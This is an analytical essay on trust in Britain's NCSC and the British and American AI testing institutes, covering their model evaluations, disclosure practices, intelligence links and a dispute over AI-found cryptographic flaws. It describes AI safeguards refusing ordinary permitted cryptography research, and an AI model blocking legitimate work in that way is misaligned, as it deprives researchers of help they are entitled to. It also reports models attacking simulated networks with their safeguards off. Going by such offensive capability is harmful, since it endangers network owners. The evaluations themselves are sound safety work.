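His claim that industry was "universally in favour" was already hard to reconcile with his own remark about poisoned relations with Silicon Valley. Apple, Google and Microsoft later signed the public letter against the ghost proposal, although a company could support putting the centre inside GCHQ and still oppose GCHQ on encryption. Writing after he moved to the private sector, he also conceded that there was "much more for government to do" to fulfil its part of the partnership with industry.

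Companies' behaviour is better evidence than a former director's account of it. Victims bring the NCSC problems that could embarrass them, some presumably because they trust it to be discreet. But a company whose factories have stopped may call the NCSC because it needs help, whatever it thinks of GCHQ. The number of tips also doesn't show how many victims considered calling but didn't.

The Breaches Survey covers trust only in its longer interviews. Some participants wanted the NCSC to continue its current efforts but warned that the government could send out too much advice. Some businesses also doubted that government systems were secure, and so wondered whether guidance that appeared to come from the government really did. One manager at a medium-sized business said that "they need to make sure their own systems are safe". This is a more practical worry than the one about GCHQ's two missions.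 Criminals can also exploit a well-known name, and the NCSC's website now has a page to help people spot scammers who claim to be from the NCSC.

Forty-four interviews cannot show how common such doubts are. The large survey has no question about trust, and even if it did, it might not show this either. Ipsos thanks the NCSC, among others, for supporting or promoting the survey, and managers who distrust the centre may be less willing to spend 24 minutes on the phone for a study it backs.

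Specialists are a separate audience, and Hannigan thought the NCSC could win their respect only by being open. The evidence about them consists of individual reactions. Researchers reported faults in the contact-tracing app and got a quick public answer, while others accused the government of censorship after the advice about Apple disappeared. These cases suggest that specialists judge the NCSC by what it does each time, but those who comment in public may not be typical of specialists in general.

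### Could anyone isolate the effect of openness?

None of the evidence described here separates the effect of openness from the effects of everything else that changed in 2016. The government opened a new centre, gave it more money, merged several confusing bodies into one, started blocking attacks automatically and began explaining itself in public, all at about the same time. Any improvement since then could have come from any one of these changes or several together. Phone and software makers were also independently improving their products.

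A before-and-after comparison cannot settle this, but an experiment could settle part of it. The NCSC could send a few thousand randomly chosen firms a plain instruction to turn on two-step verification, and send a similar group the same instruction with the reasons for it, the limits of the evidence and the author's name. If more firms in the second group followed the advice, the added information would explain the increase.

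The Breaches Survey could test quite cheaply whether mentioning GCHQ affects businesses' willingness to report attacks, because Ipsos already puts some questions to a random half of the sample. Interviewers could ask one half whether they would report a serious attack to "the government's National Cyber Security Centre", and add "which is part of GCHQ" when asking the other half. With a little over 1,000 businesses in each half, a gap of about four or five percentage points would usually be too large to attribute to chance, though weighting the results would raise that threshold somewhat. Ipsos would have to question security researchers separately, since a random sample of British businesses contains very few of them.

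## How open are the British and American government AI institutes?

Nobody has yet measured how much the words "part of GCHQ" affect trust in the NCSC's advice. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) allow a rough comparison, because they are government bodies that do technical security work but don't belong to an intelligence agency. Both test advanced AI models to find out, for example, how much a model could help someone break into a company's network or make a biological weapon.

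### Two institutes, five names

The British government opened AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within DSIT, the science and technology department. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference. ADS, a trade body for the aerospace and defence industries, explains in *UK AI Security Institute established* that the name reflects a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that DSIT also created a team inside the institute to work on criminal misuse.

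In July 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on its blog in November 2026.

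The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", as reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The centre stayed within the agency, according to NIST (2025).

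The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* records that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI therefore took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's website still uses both abbreviations, and most of the centre's work appeared under the older one.

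CAISI's leadership has been less settled than its mandate. Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, continued to oversee the centre, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House, where they would report to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director.

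Like the NCSC, AISI has no legal existence separate from its parent, but its parent is an ordinary department, not a secret agency like GCHQ. Neither AI institute gathers intelligence, so testers who find a weakness have no colleagues in the same organisation who would like to exploit it.

CAISI does have a different pair of missions that can conflict, which are to evaluate AI systems and to help American companies sell theirs. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include evaluating American and foreign systems and working with NIST staff to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. In March 2026, its focus areas also included shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI (NIST, 2026).

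### What they publish

AISI publishes test results on its blog, along with research papers, a research agenda and a report on trends in advanced AI. Its research goes well beyond cyber attacks. Some of its staff study how to supervise an AI system that may not share its operators' aims, and AISI published in the journal *Science* a large study of how chatbots persuade people.

AISI also gives the full names and former employers of its leading scientists, several of whom came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who once led a team at OpenAI, was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser until September 2026, when she became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A reader who worries that former OpenAI staff might go easy on OpenAI can at least see who they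 are. Nobody can check the background of the NCSC's David C. in the same way. CAISI discloses less about its staff than AISI does. NIST has named CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, but the title page of the centre's longest recent evaluation lists no individual authors.

AISI's most widely used product is probably Inspect, a free and open-source program for testing AI models. An evaluator gives Inspect a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a way to score the answers. Inspect runs the test and keeps a log. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. CAISI is one of them. A shared tool makes it much easier for one laboratory to repeat another's test, but the laboratory also needs the tasks, which the institutes often keep private.

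CAISI puts more of its effort into guidance on how to test. The titles NIST lists include a paper on the statistics of evaluations and a review of how organisations monitor AI systems after release. The centre has also published a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability an AI system gives its user, and is taking public comments on it until 22 February 2027. This consultation gives the public a more formal way to challenge official advice than the email address at the end of an NCSC blog post.

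### CAISI's test of a Chinese model

On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download the numbers that make it work and run it on their own computers. CAISI published its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) a month later. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025.

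These are some of the scores, as percentages:

| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known browser flaws into attacks) | Yes | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | Yes | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
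| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | Yes | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disputed this, mainly because the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test, evidently PortBench. CAISI has a good reason to keep that test private, because developers could otherwise train a model on the answers. But this prevents outsiders from examining the strongest evidence against the company's claim. They can check the direction of the result, since GLM-5.2 also trails Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, though by 12 points rather than the 19 on CAISI's test.

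The comparison with GPT-5.2 requires more trust from readers than any single score does. CAISI used item response theory, a standard statistical method, to combine results from many tests. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. A gain of 400 points on the resulting scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solved a task half the time would then solve it about 91% of the time. But the result depends on which tests CAISI includes. A scale built only from GPQA Diamond would have shown almost no gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8.

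CAISI was candid about choices that could have affected the results. It disclosed that it had tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to offer users that version. It also said it had reproduced two of the company's published results to rule out mistakes in its set-up. It used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests and reported that scores were 5–10% lower without it. It warned that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

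Publishing exact figures also lets readers notice inconsistencies. Six days later, the two institutes released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model. It lists GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24%, not the 21.4% published earlier. The institutes did not explain the difference, which may be due to chance or a change in the set-up, but it is too small to change either assessment's conclusion.

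A larger concern is that every assessment of a named model in NIST's list since the 2025 renaming is of a Chinese one. The British reports on Huawei left readers with a similar problem, because there were no such reports on its rivals. CAISI does better, since it puts American models in the same tables and gave GLM-5.2 credit where it did well. For example, it reported that none of the publicly known attacks it tried could trick the model into working for an attacker. But American models appear mostly for comparison, and CAISI has published no equivalent 21-page report on the weaknesses of GPT-5.5.

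### AISI's test of two OpenAI models

AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. That range has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Its builders left it weakly defended and planted a route through it.

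Zero Energy is harder because it has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to find its own way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that those two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

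The model could still fail on some runs despite its twelve successes. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). A reader can be fairly confident that the rate on this network is above 78%, but not that it is 99%. There may also have been runs that crashed or that AISI's staff stopped, since AISI's claim covers only "every completed run". Those would matter if the model had been struggling when they ended.

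AISI said plainly that it had tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9 lists two more limits. The simulation had no security team watching for intruders, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. AISI deserves credit for making this mistake public, because hardly anyone outside could have discovered it.

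Repeating the experiment would be very difficult because a researcher would need a copy of the network and a version of the model that OpenAI does not offer to the public. With GLM-5.2, a university with enough hardware could download the same model and run the public tests the same week. The difference comes mostly from the models and only partly from the institutes' attitudes to openness. The table shows what readers can check in each evaluation.

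| | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | AISI on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Anyone can download it | The public can use the models only with safeguards on |
| Tasks | Several benchmarks are public, but PortBench and the questions that test safeguards are not | Readers rely on AISI's description of the network |
| Scores | A figure for each benchmark | Success or failure in each completed run |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error for nearly every score | Readers can work it out from the number of runs |
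| Method | Settings, prompts and known departures from other evaluators | A paper published with the blog post, though readers have to trust AISI on how much the head start mattered |

### What can a citizen demand?

Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers the Cabinet Office, as it covered DSIT, so a request about AISI has legal force, unlike a request to the NCSC. Exemptions could still block much of it. For example, a researcher might write to the Cabinet Office about Zero Energy and ask for four things.

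The first is the number of runs that AISI started but did not complete. Officials would struggle to explain how releasing it could do any harm, so the researcher would probably get it.

The second is a full record of one successful attack. A criminal might learn from it, so officials could cite the exemptions for national security or crime prevention, though the researcher could dispute that releasing it would cause harm.

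The researcher also wants the terms on which OpenAI supplied its models. Section 43 protects commercial interests, unless the public interest favours disclosure, and section 41 protects information that someone gave the government in confidence. A contract is usually harder to withhold under section 41 than a document the company wrote alone, because both sides agreed its terms.

The last item is the NCSC's advice on the network, since AISI consulted the NCSC when building its harder ranges. Section 23 covers that advice, as it covers the NCSC's letters to hospitals. Working more closely with the NCSC therefore puts more of AISI's files outside the public's right of access.

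American law treats CAISI in broadly the same way. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers NIST, which normally has 20 working days to respond to a request. The Act's exemptions protect properly classified information, companies' trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and officials' internal deliberations. A requester who is refused or gets no answer can sue, and the judge can read the disputed documents. No single exemption is as broad as section 23, but officials can withhold nearly as much by using classification and the separate laws that protect intelligence agencies' activities.

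Two features of the American system could limit what the public learns. The first is a type of contract called a cooperative research and development agreement, which CAISI has signed with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation. The law governing these agreements lets an agency withhold some commercially sensitive results for up to five years. If CAISI's agreements with AI developers take the same form, someone who requests results about a model might not receive them until long after people have stopped using it.

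The other is the reported move to the White House. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which the President's science adviser runs, answers requests under the Freedom of Information Act. But the Act does not cover White House staff whose only function is to advise the President. Public access to the three officials' files might therefore depend on which office they joined.

### What do the companies control?

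AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and CAISI's agreements with companies are voluntary too. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Knowledge Hub Media, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*). AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and says its work with companies brings "privileged access to their development approaches".

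Neither institute appears to have published the terms that matter most to readers of its evaluations: whether a company may see a draft, remove confidential details, delay publication or stop it altogether. Some of these rights would be sensible. A developer can correct factual errors, and if testers find a way around a model's safeguards, the developer needs time to fix it, just as a software maker needs time to write a patch. A veto would be much more serious, because the institute could then publish only the results that companies were willing to accept.

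An institute that relies on the goodwill of the companies that supply it has a reason to avoid upsetting them, even if they have no veto. The Zero Energy results are weak evidence against this worry because, although alarming, they also showed how capable OpenAI's models were, which OpenAI may not have minded. A report that an American company's safeguards were easy to defeat would be a better test of AISI's independence.

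Another government can also interfere with AISI's work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a September 2026 *Politico* report which revealed that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Its published results therefore depend on decisions made in Washington as well as by its staff and the companies.

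Soon after it opened, AISI announced that it would publish only some of its results and withhold commercially or nationally sensitive material. The policy is reasonable for a body that tests whether models can help make weapons, since a detailed account of a successful answer could itself serve as instructions. But a reader who finds no report on a model can't tell whether AISI never tested it, found nothing of interest or found something too dangerous to publish.

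### How close are the intelligence agencies?

AISI has never belonged to GCHQ, but its interim director in mid-2026, Adam Beaumont, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer. His official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, describes his national security career in general terms. The institute also works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In October 2026, AISI, the NCSC and two departments shared a press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

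The Laboratory for AI Security Research is a more permanent link. Ministers announced it in November 2024, with partners including GCHQ, the NCSC, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and universities such as Oxford. The laboratory studies how AI affects national security. Some academics who work with it publish their research, but Section 23 covers anything that GCHQ contributes.

CAISI's official tasks go further in one way, because they explicitly include developing and running evaluations with the Department of Defense and the American intelligence agencies. The officials who were due to move to the White House would also have found an intelligence chief with a large say in AI policy. Reuters reported that in October Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI.

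CAISI's mandate is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that someone else leads the classified ones. President Biden divided the work this way in a memorandum in October 2024. He gave voluntary, unclassified testing to CAISI's predecessor, told the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' ability to help with cyber attacks, and assigned nuclear risks to the Department of Energy. It is unclear how much of that arrangement survives under Trump.

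The institutes have good reasons to keep some tests classified. An examiner testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon has to know the right answer, and the question alone might reveal sensitive information. But a model could do badly on CAISI's public tests and much better on a secret one, and someone who read only the published report would be wrongly reassured.

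## Does a security focus cost an AI institute the trust of researchers?

Researchers who read CAISI's public reports cannot know what the government's classified tests found. When the UK and US governments renamed their institutes in 2025, critics, including researchers, feared that the institutes would drop research on bias, rights and wider social harms to focus on security, and would lose independence as they moved closer to defence and intelligence agencies. Supporters expected the narrower focus to bring better expertise, more access to companies' models and firmer political backing.

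### The argument over the names

When the British government announced AISI's new name, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, was deeply concerned that the government had excluded bias. He thought it unclear whether ministers still had a plan for the harms AISI would no longer address. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a downgrade of ethics and argued that public confidence needed safeguards and oversight as well as security.

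Peter Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Ian Hogarth, then its chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start, and he welcomed a closer partnership with the national security community. But the government had promised at the institute's launch to explore every kind of risk, including social harms such as bias and misinformation. Ministers had narrowed that promise, even if the scientists' daily work stayed much the same.

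In the United States, the change began before the institute was renamed. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent new terms to the outside researchers who worked with its AI institute, dropping any mention of AI safety, responsible AI or fairness and asking for work on reducing "ideological bias". One researcher criticised this but would not be named for fear of reprisal, which is some evidence of lost trust. Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit research group EleutherAI, was not surprised that the institute had to rewrite its plans to survive. Survival is probably the best argument for the renaming. A government hostile to the word "safety" might otherwise have closed the institute, which still tests models as CAISI.

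### What the institutes have done since

AISI seems to have kept its word not to focus on bias. Its May 2025 research agenda covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological misuse, crime, loss of control over AI systems and AI's influence on people. Discrimination is not among the main subjects, so AISI's research will probably do little to help someone wrongly refused a job or a benefit by an algorithm. Supporters of this focus could reasonably reply that the data and equality regulators, unlike AISI, already have legal powers over such cases.

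AISI still studies social harms that have little to do with hackers or weapons, despite fears that it would drop them altogether. Its study of persuasion in *Science*, which involved nearly 77,000 people, found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. AISI has also surveyed the public about AI and emotional support, and about a third of participants had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year.

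CAISI's critics have more evidence. In September 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did. This is a legitimate kind of bias to measure. But CAISI does not appear to have tested whether American models favour the US government's account of events, so a researcher could fairly conclude that it is interested in bias only when a competitor's models show it.

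The supporters' predictions have also had mixed results. AISI has money, staff and agreements with leading companies, but its security focus did not stop the White House from interrupting its access to American models. CAISI signed new testing agreements but soon lost its director.

### Do researchers trust them?

There seems to be no published survey on whether AI researchers trust either institute, so the evidence comes from what researchers do. AISI has attracted scientists from leading AI companies. In July 2025 AISI and its partners opened a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. By early 2026 they had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. Evaluators elsewhere have also adopted Inspect.

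All this is encouraging, but a researcher could do any of it without trusting AISI very much. Inspect's users can read its code, so they don't have to take AISI's word for anything. Academics apply for grants because they need money. People who object to working near the intelligence agencies don't apply for jobs at AISI, and nobody counts them. The fund also shows how hard it is to stay independent, since Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, was one of the original partners.

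The evidence rules out a general boycott. A security focus has not stopped capable researchers from joining AISI, taking its money or using its software. There is much less evidence about CAISI, which says little about who works there.

### The dispute over cryptography

In December 2026 some researchers said openly that they distrusted the National Security Agency (NSA), but the NSA is an intelligence agency with the same two missions as GCHQ, not an AI institute.

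Much of the internet's security relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers.

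By then newspapers were reporting that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause their cryptographic research. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), an essay by an academic cryptographer, traces the story to a *Financial Times* report of 4 December. According to that report, the agency had also asked the companies to confine further work to small teams that cooperated with it. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had been talking privately to the government since the summer, and that it was unclear whether all of them had paused.

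The reported dates are not quite consistent. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports that Anthropic stopped the research in October and Google and OpenAI stopped in November, but also that the order came in the week before the government's public warning of about 2 December. Perhaps the NSA asked more than once. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause.

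The NSA responded on 8 December. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), it said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but was helping to protect the companies from foreign spies. DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. Both accounts could be true, since officials might ask companies to stop one line of research and think of this as protecting it.

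Stricter rules may follow for AI work on cryptography. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a republished Reuters report, relied on two people familiar with the agency's thinking. The ideas under discussion included requiring security clearances for sensitive work, limiting what commercial users could do, and giving the NSA a first look at any important finding. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) described a directive that would cut academics off from AI tools for encryption research, but said the NSA's legal authority to impose one was unclear. Reuters described only proposals, so Democracy Now!'s stronger account needs some caution.

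### Caution about disclosure, or a halt to research?

There is a good case for keeping the details secret for a while. The flaw is in the mathematics, so no company can fix it by sending every user a patch, as Microsoft can with a flaw in Windows. Each organisation has to replace the affected encryption in its own systems, and even Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish before the first half of 2027. If they published a working attack now, criminals might be able to use it against everyone who had not yet switched. American officials also feared that China might steal the research, according to VandeHei.

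Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and called responsible disclosure essential (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she distinguished between taking care over what to publish and slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If those experts stop trying, the cipher is no safer, and its users learn less about its flaws. She also doubted that governments could keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies.

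GCHQ's own history supports her last point, since academics took only a few years to rediscover the public-key cryptography it was keeping secret. Today's gap may be much shorter. Wheatley reports estimates that the best Chinese models are about 90 days behind the leading American ones, while the two companies need roughly six months to replace their encryption. The secret could last longer than 90 days, because a rival with an equally capable model would still have to look in the right place and spend enough on computing. But nobody should plan on it lasting until every hospital and bank has replaced its encryption.

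Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and she discloses this commercial interest. Her argument does not depend on her motives, and others made it too. Castro (2026) argued in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding flaws could leave American consumers, companies and the government more exposed. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Requiring clearances might also force foreign staff at American companies to abandon research they had started.

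Some people in the industry disagree. Grubbs reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed government authority over sensitive cryptographic research. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, suggested reserving certain dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their statement but followed only part of her advice. Restricting access to the findings is the kind of caution she supports. But the companies also promised safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and those safeguards can slow legitimate research. Days later, Anthropic introduced rules for all its customers. Grubbs quotes Anthropic's warning that the safeguards may block some permitted work, including parts of number theory and the design of new cryptography.

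Anthropic expects the rules to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, or fewer than 6 in every 100,000. The share could be much higher among cryptography researchers, because most customers never ask about cryptanalysis. If cryptography research accounted for 10 sessions in every 100,000, the safeguards could interrupt nearly 60% of those sessions and still meet Anthropic's estimate. Grubbs says the models have already refused ordinary academic requests from colleagues that the same models would have helped with a few weeks earlier.

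Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but he distrusts the NSA, which he accuses of having tried for half a century to strangle independent research in cryptography. He mocked its denial. His essay is one angry academic's opinion, written while the facts were still coming out, but the conflict of interest behind it is real. As Soghoian told Reuters, "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". An agency that stores encrypted messages can read them later if it learns how to break the cipher, so a few months' head start on a discovery would be valuable to it even if everyone switched ciphers afterwards.

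The NSA's conduct is also some evidence that it cares about defence and not only code-breaking. It publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption, even though this should make foreign messages harder for it to read as well. According to VandeHei, it issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected.

### Would the NCSC's methods work for an AI institute?

The NCSC's openness works best when readers can check its advice for themselves, as they can with three random words. Three sets of AI discoveries in cryptography differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two attacks in July. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other improved on known attacks against a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. *some notes about anthropics new results*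 (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme by running the code for a few hours. A computer can check a formal proof of the AES result, but a human expert still has to confirm that the proof is about the right statement. Outsiders have no code to run or account to read for the December findings.

A bank can still sensibly follow the government's December advice, because the post-quantum standards are public and cryptographers have studied them for years. But it cannot check how urgently it needs to move. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" on the same day that it and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately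 reconcile the two statements. AISI's readers are in a similar position after the Zero Energy test. They can strengthen their networks at little risk, but they have to trust AISI about how soon they will need to.

Secrecy also does more harm to trust when the government benefits from it. If AISI's testers found a way to make a model write attacks on a popular phone, GCHQ would have an obvious use for it. AISI and CAISI do not appear to have published any policy on weaknesses in AI models that resembles the Equities Process or the NCSC's promise to disclose flaws that outsiders report. A researcher who reports a weakness to AISI therefore has less assurance that it will be disclosed than one who reports a website's flaw to the NCSC, even though the NCSC is part of GCHQ.

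The NCSC also has the advantage of rarely needing a company's permission to criticise it. Its staff can buy a router or a copy of Windows and take it apart, whereas AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The engineers who examined Huawei's products also relied on the company's cooperation, and the oversight board still criticised it harshly. But the government could threaten to shut Huawei out of the British market. AISI can't threaten an American company in a similar way unless ministers and Parliament back it.

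AISI does better than the NCSC at naming its experts, but being named on a paper does not mean that a researcher can contradict the government. In the December dispute, the named critics of restrictions were professors and independent experts. Anthropic's researchers were extremely frustrated, according to one of Reuters' sources, but only in private. Civil servants at AISI would face similar pressure to keep quiet. Ian Levy argued with GCHQ's critics in public, but he was defending his employer's ideas. There is no well-known example of a scientist at AISI or CAISI publicly disputing a minister's decision about AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff would be free to do so.

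Explaining corrections should be the easiest of the NCSC's better habits to copy, though the NCSC itself did not do so when it deleted its advice about Apple. AISI has begun well by admitting the mistake that gave a model a head start in the Zero Energy test. CAISI could have added a sentence explaining why GLM-5.2's score changed within a week. Such a note takes almost no effort, and readers who have seen an institute correct small errors have more reason to believe what it says about large ones.

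### Working with an intelligence agency

VandeHei reports that the companies took their discoveries to CAISI as well as to the NSA. The public warnings came from the White House, the NSA and CISA. He also writes, without naming his sources, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thinks the government handled the cryptography problem well. The NSA's involvement in testing is public knowledge. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency had a key role in the government's voluntary programme, but the agency's deputy director would not say which companies took part.

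If VandeHei is right, an accurate CAISI report on a model's public test results could still mislead, because the NSA might be holding the model back for a reason that CAISI could not mention. Researchers would then start to attribute CAISI's silences to the NSA. AISI runs the same risk with GCHQ. It could reduce the risk by publishing in advance which kinds of finding it passes to GCHQ, who can delay a report, and for how long.

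NIST, CAISI's parent, has lost researchers' trust this way before. In 2006 it published a standard that included a method for generating random numbers, which encryption needs to make keys that nobody can guess. The following year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the method's constants could have kept a secret that let them predict its output. In 2013 newspapers reported, from Edward Snowden's documents, that the NSA had deliberately put a weakness in the method. NIST told people to stop using it and later withdrew it. Outside experts who reviewed the affair advised NIST to hire more cryptographers, so that it could consult the NSA but also judge and reject its advice.

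NIST then chose its post-quantum standards through an open competition that began in 2016. Researchers from many countries submitted designs and tried to break one another's. In 2022 two Belgian academics broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, before anyone depended on it. The NSA now wants everybody to adopt the standards that survived. If a cryptographer asked Claude to help look for the next such break, Anthropic's new safeguards might block the request.
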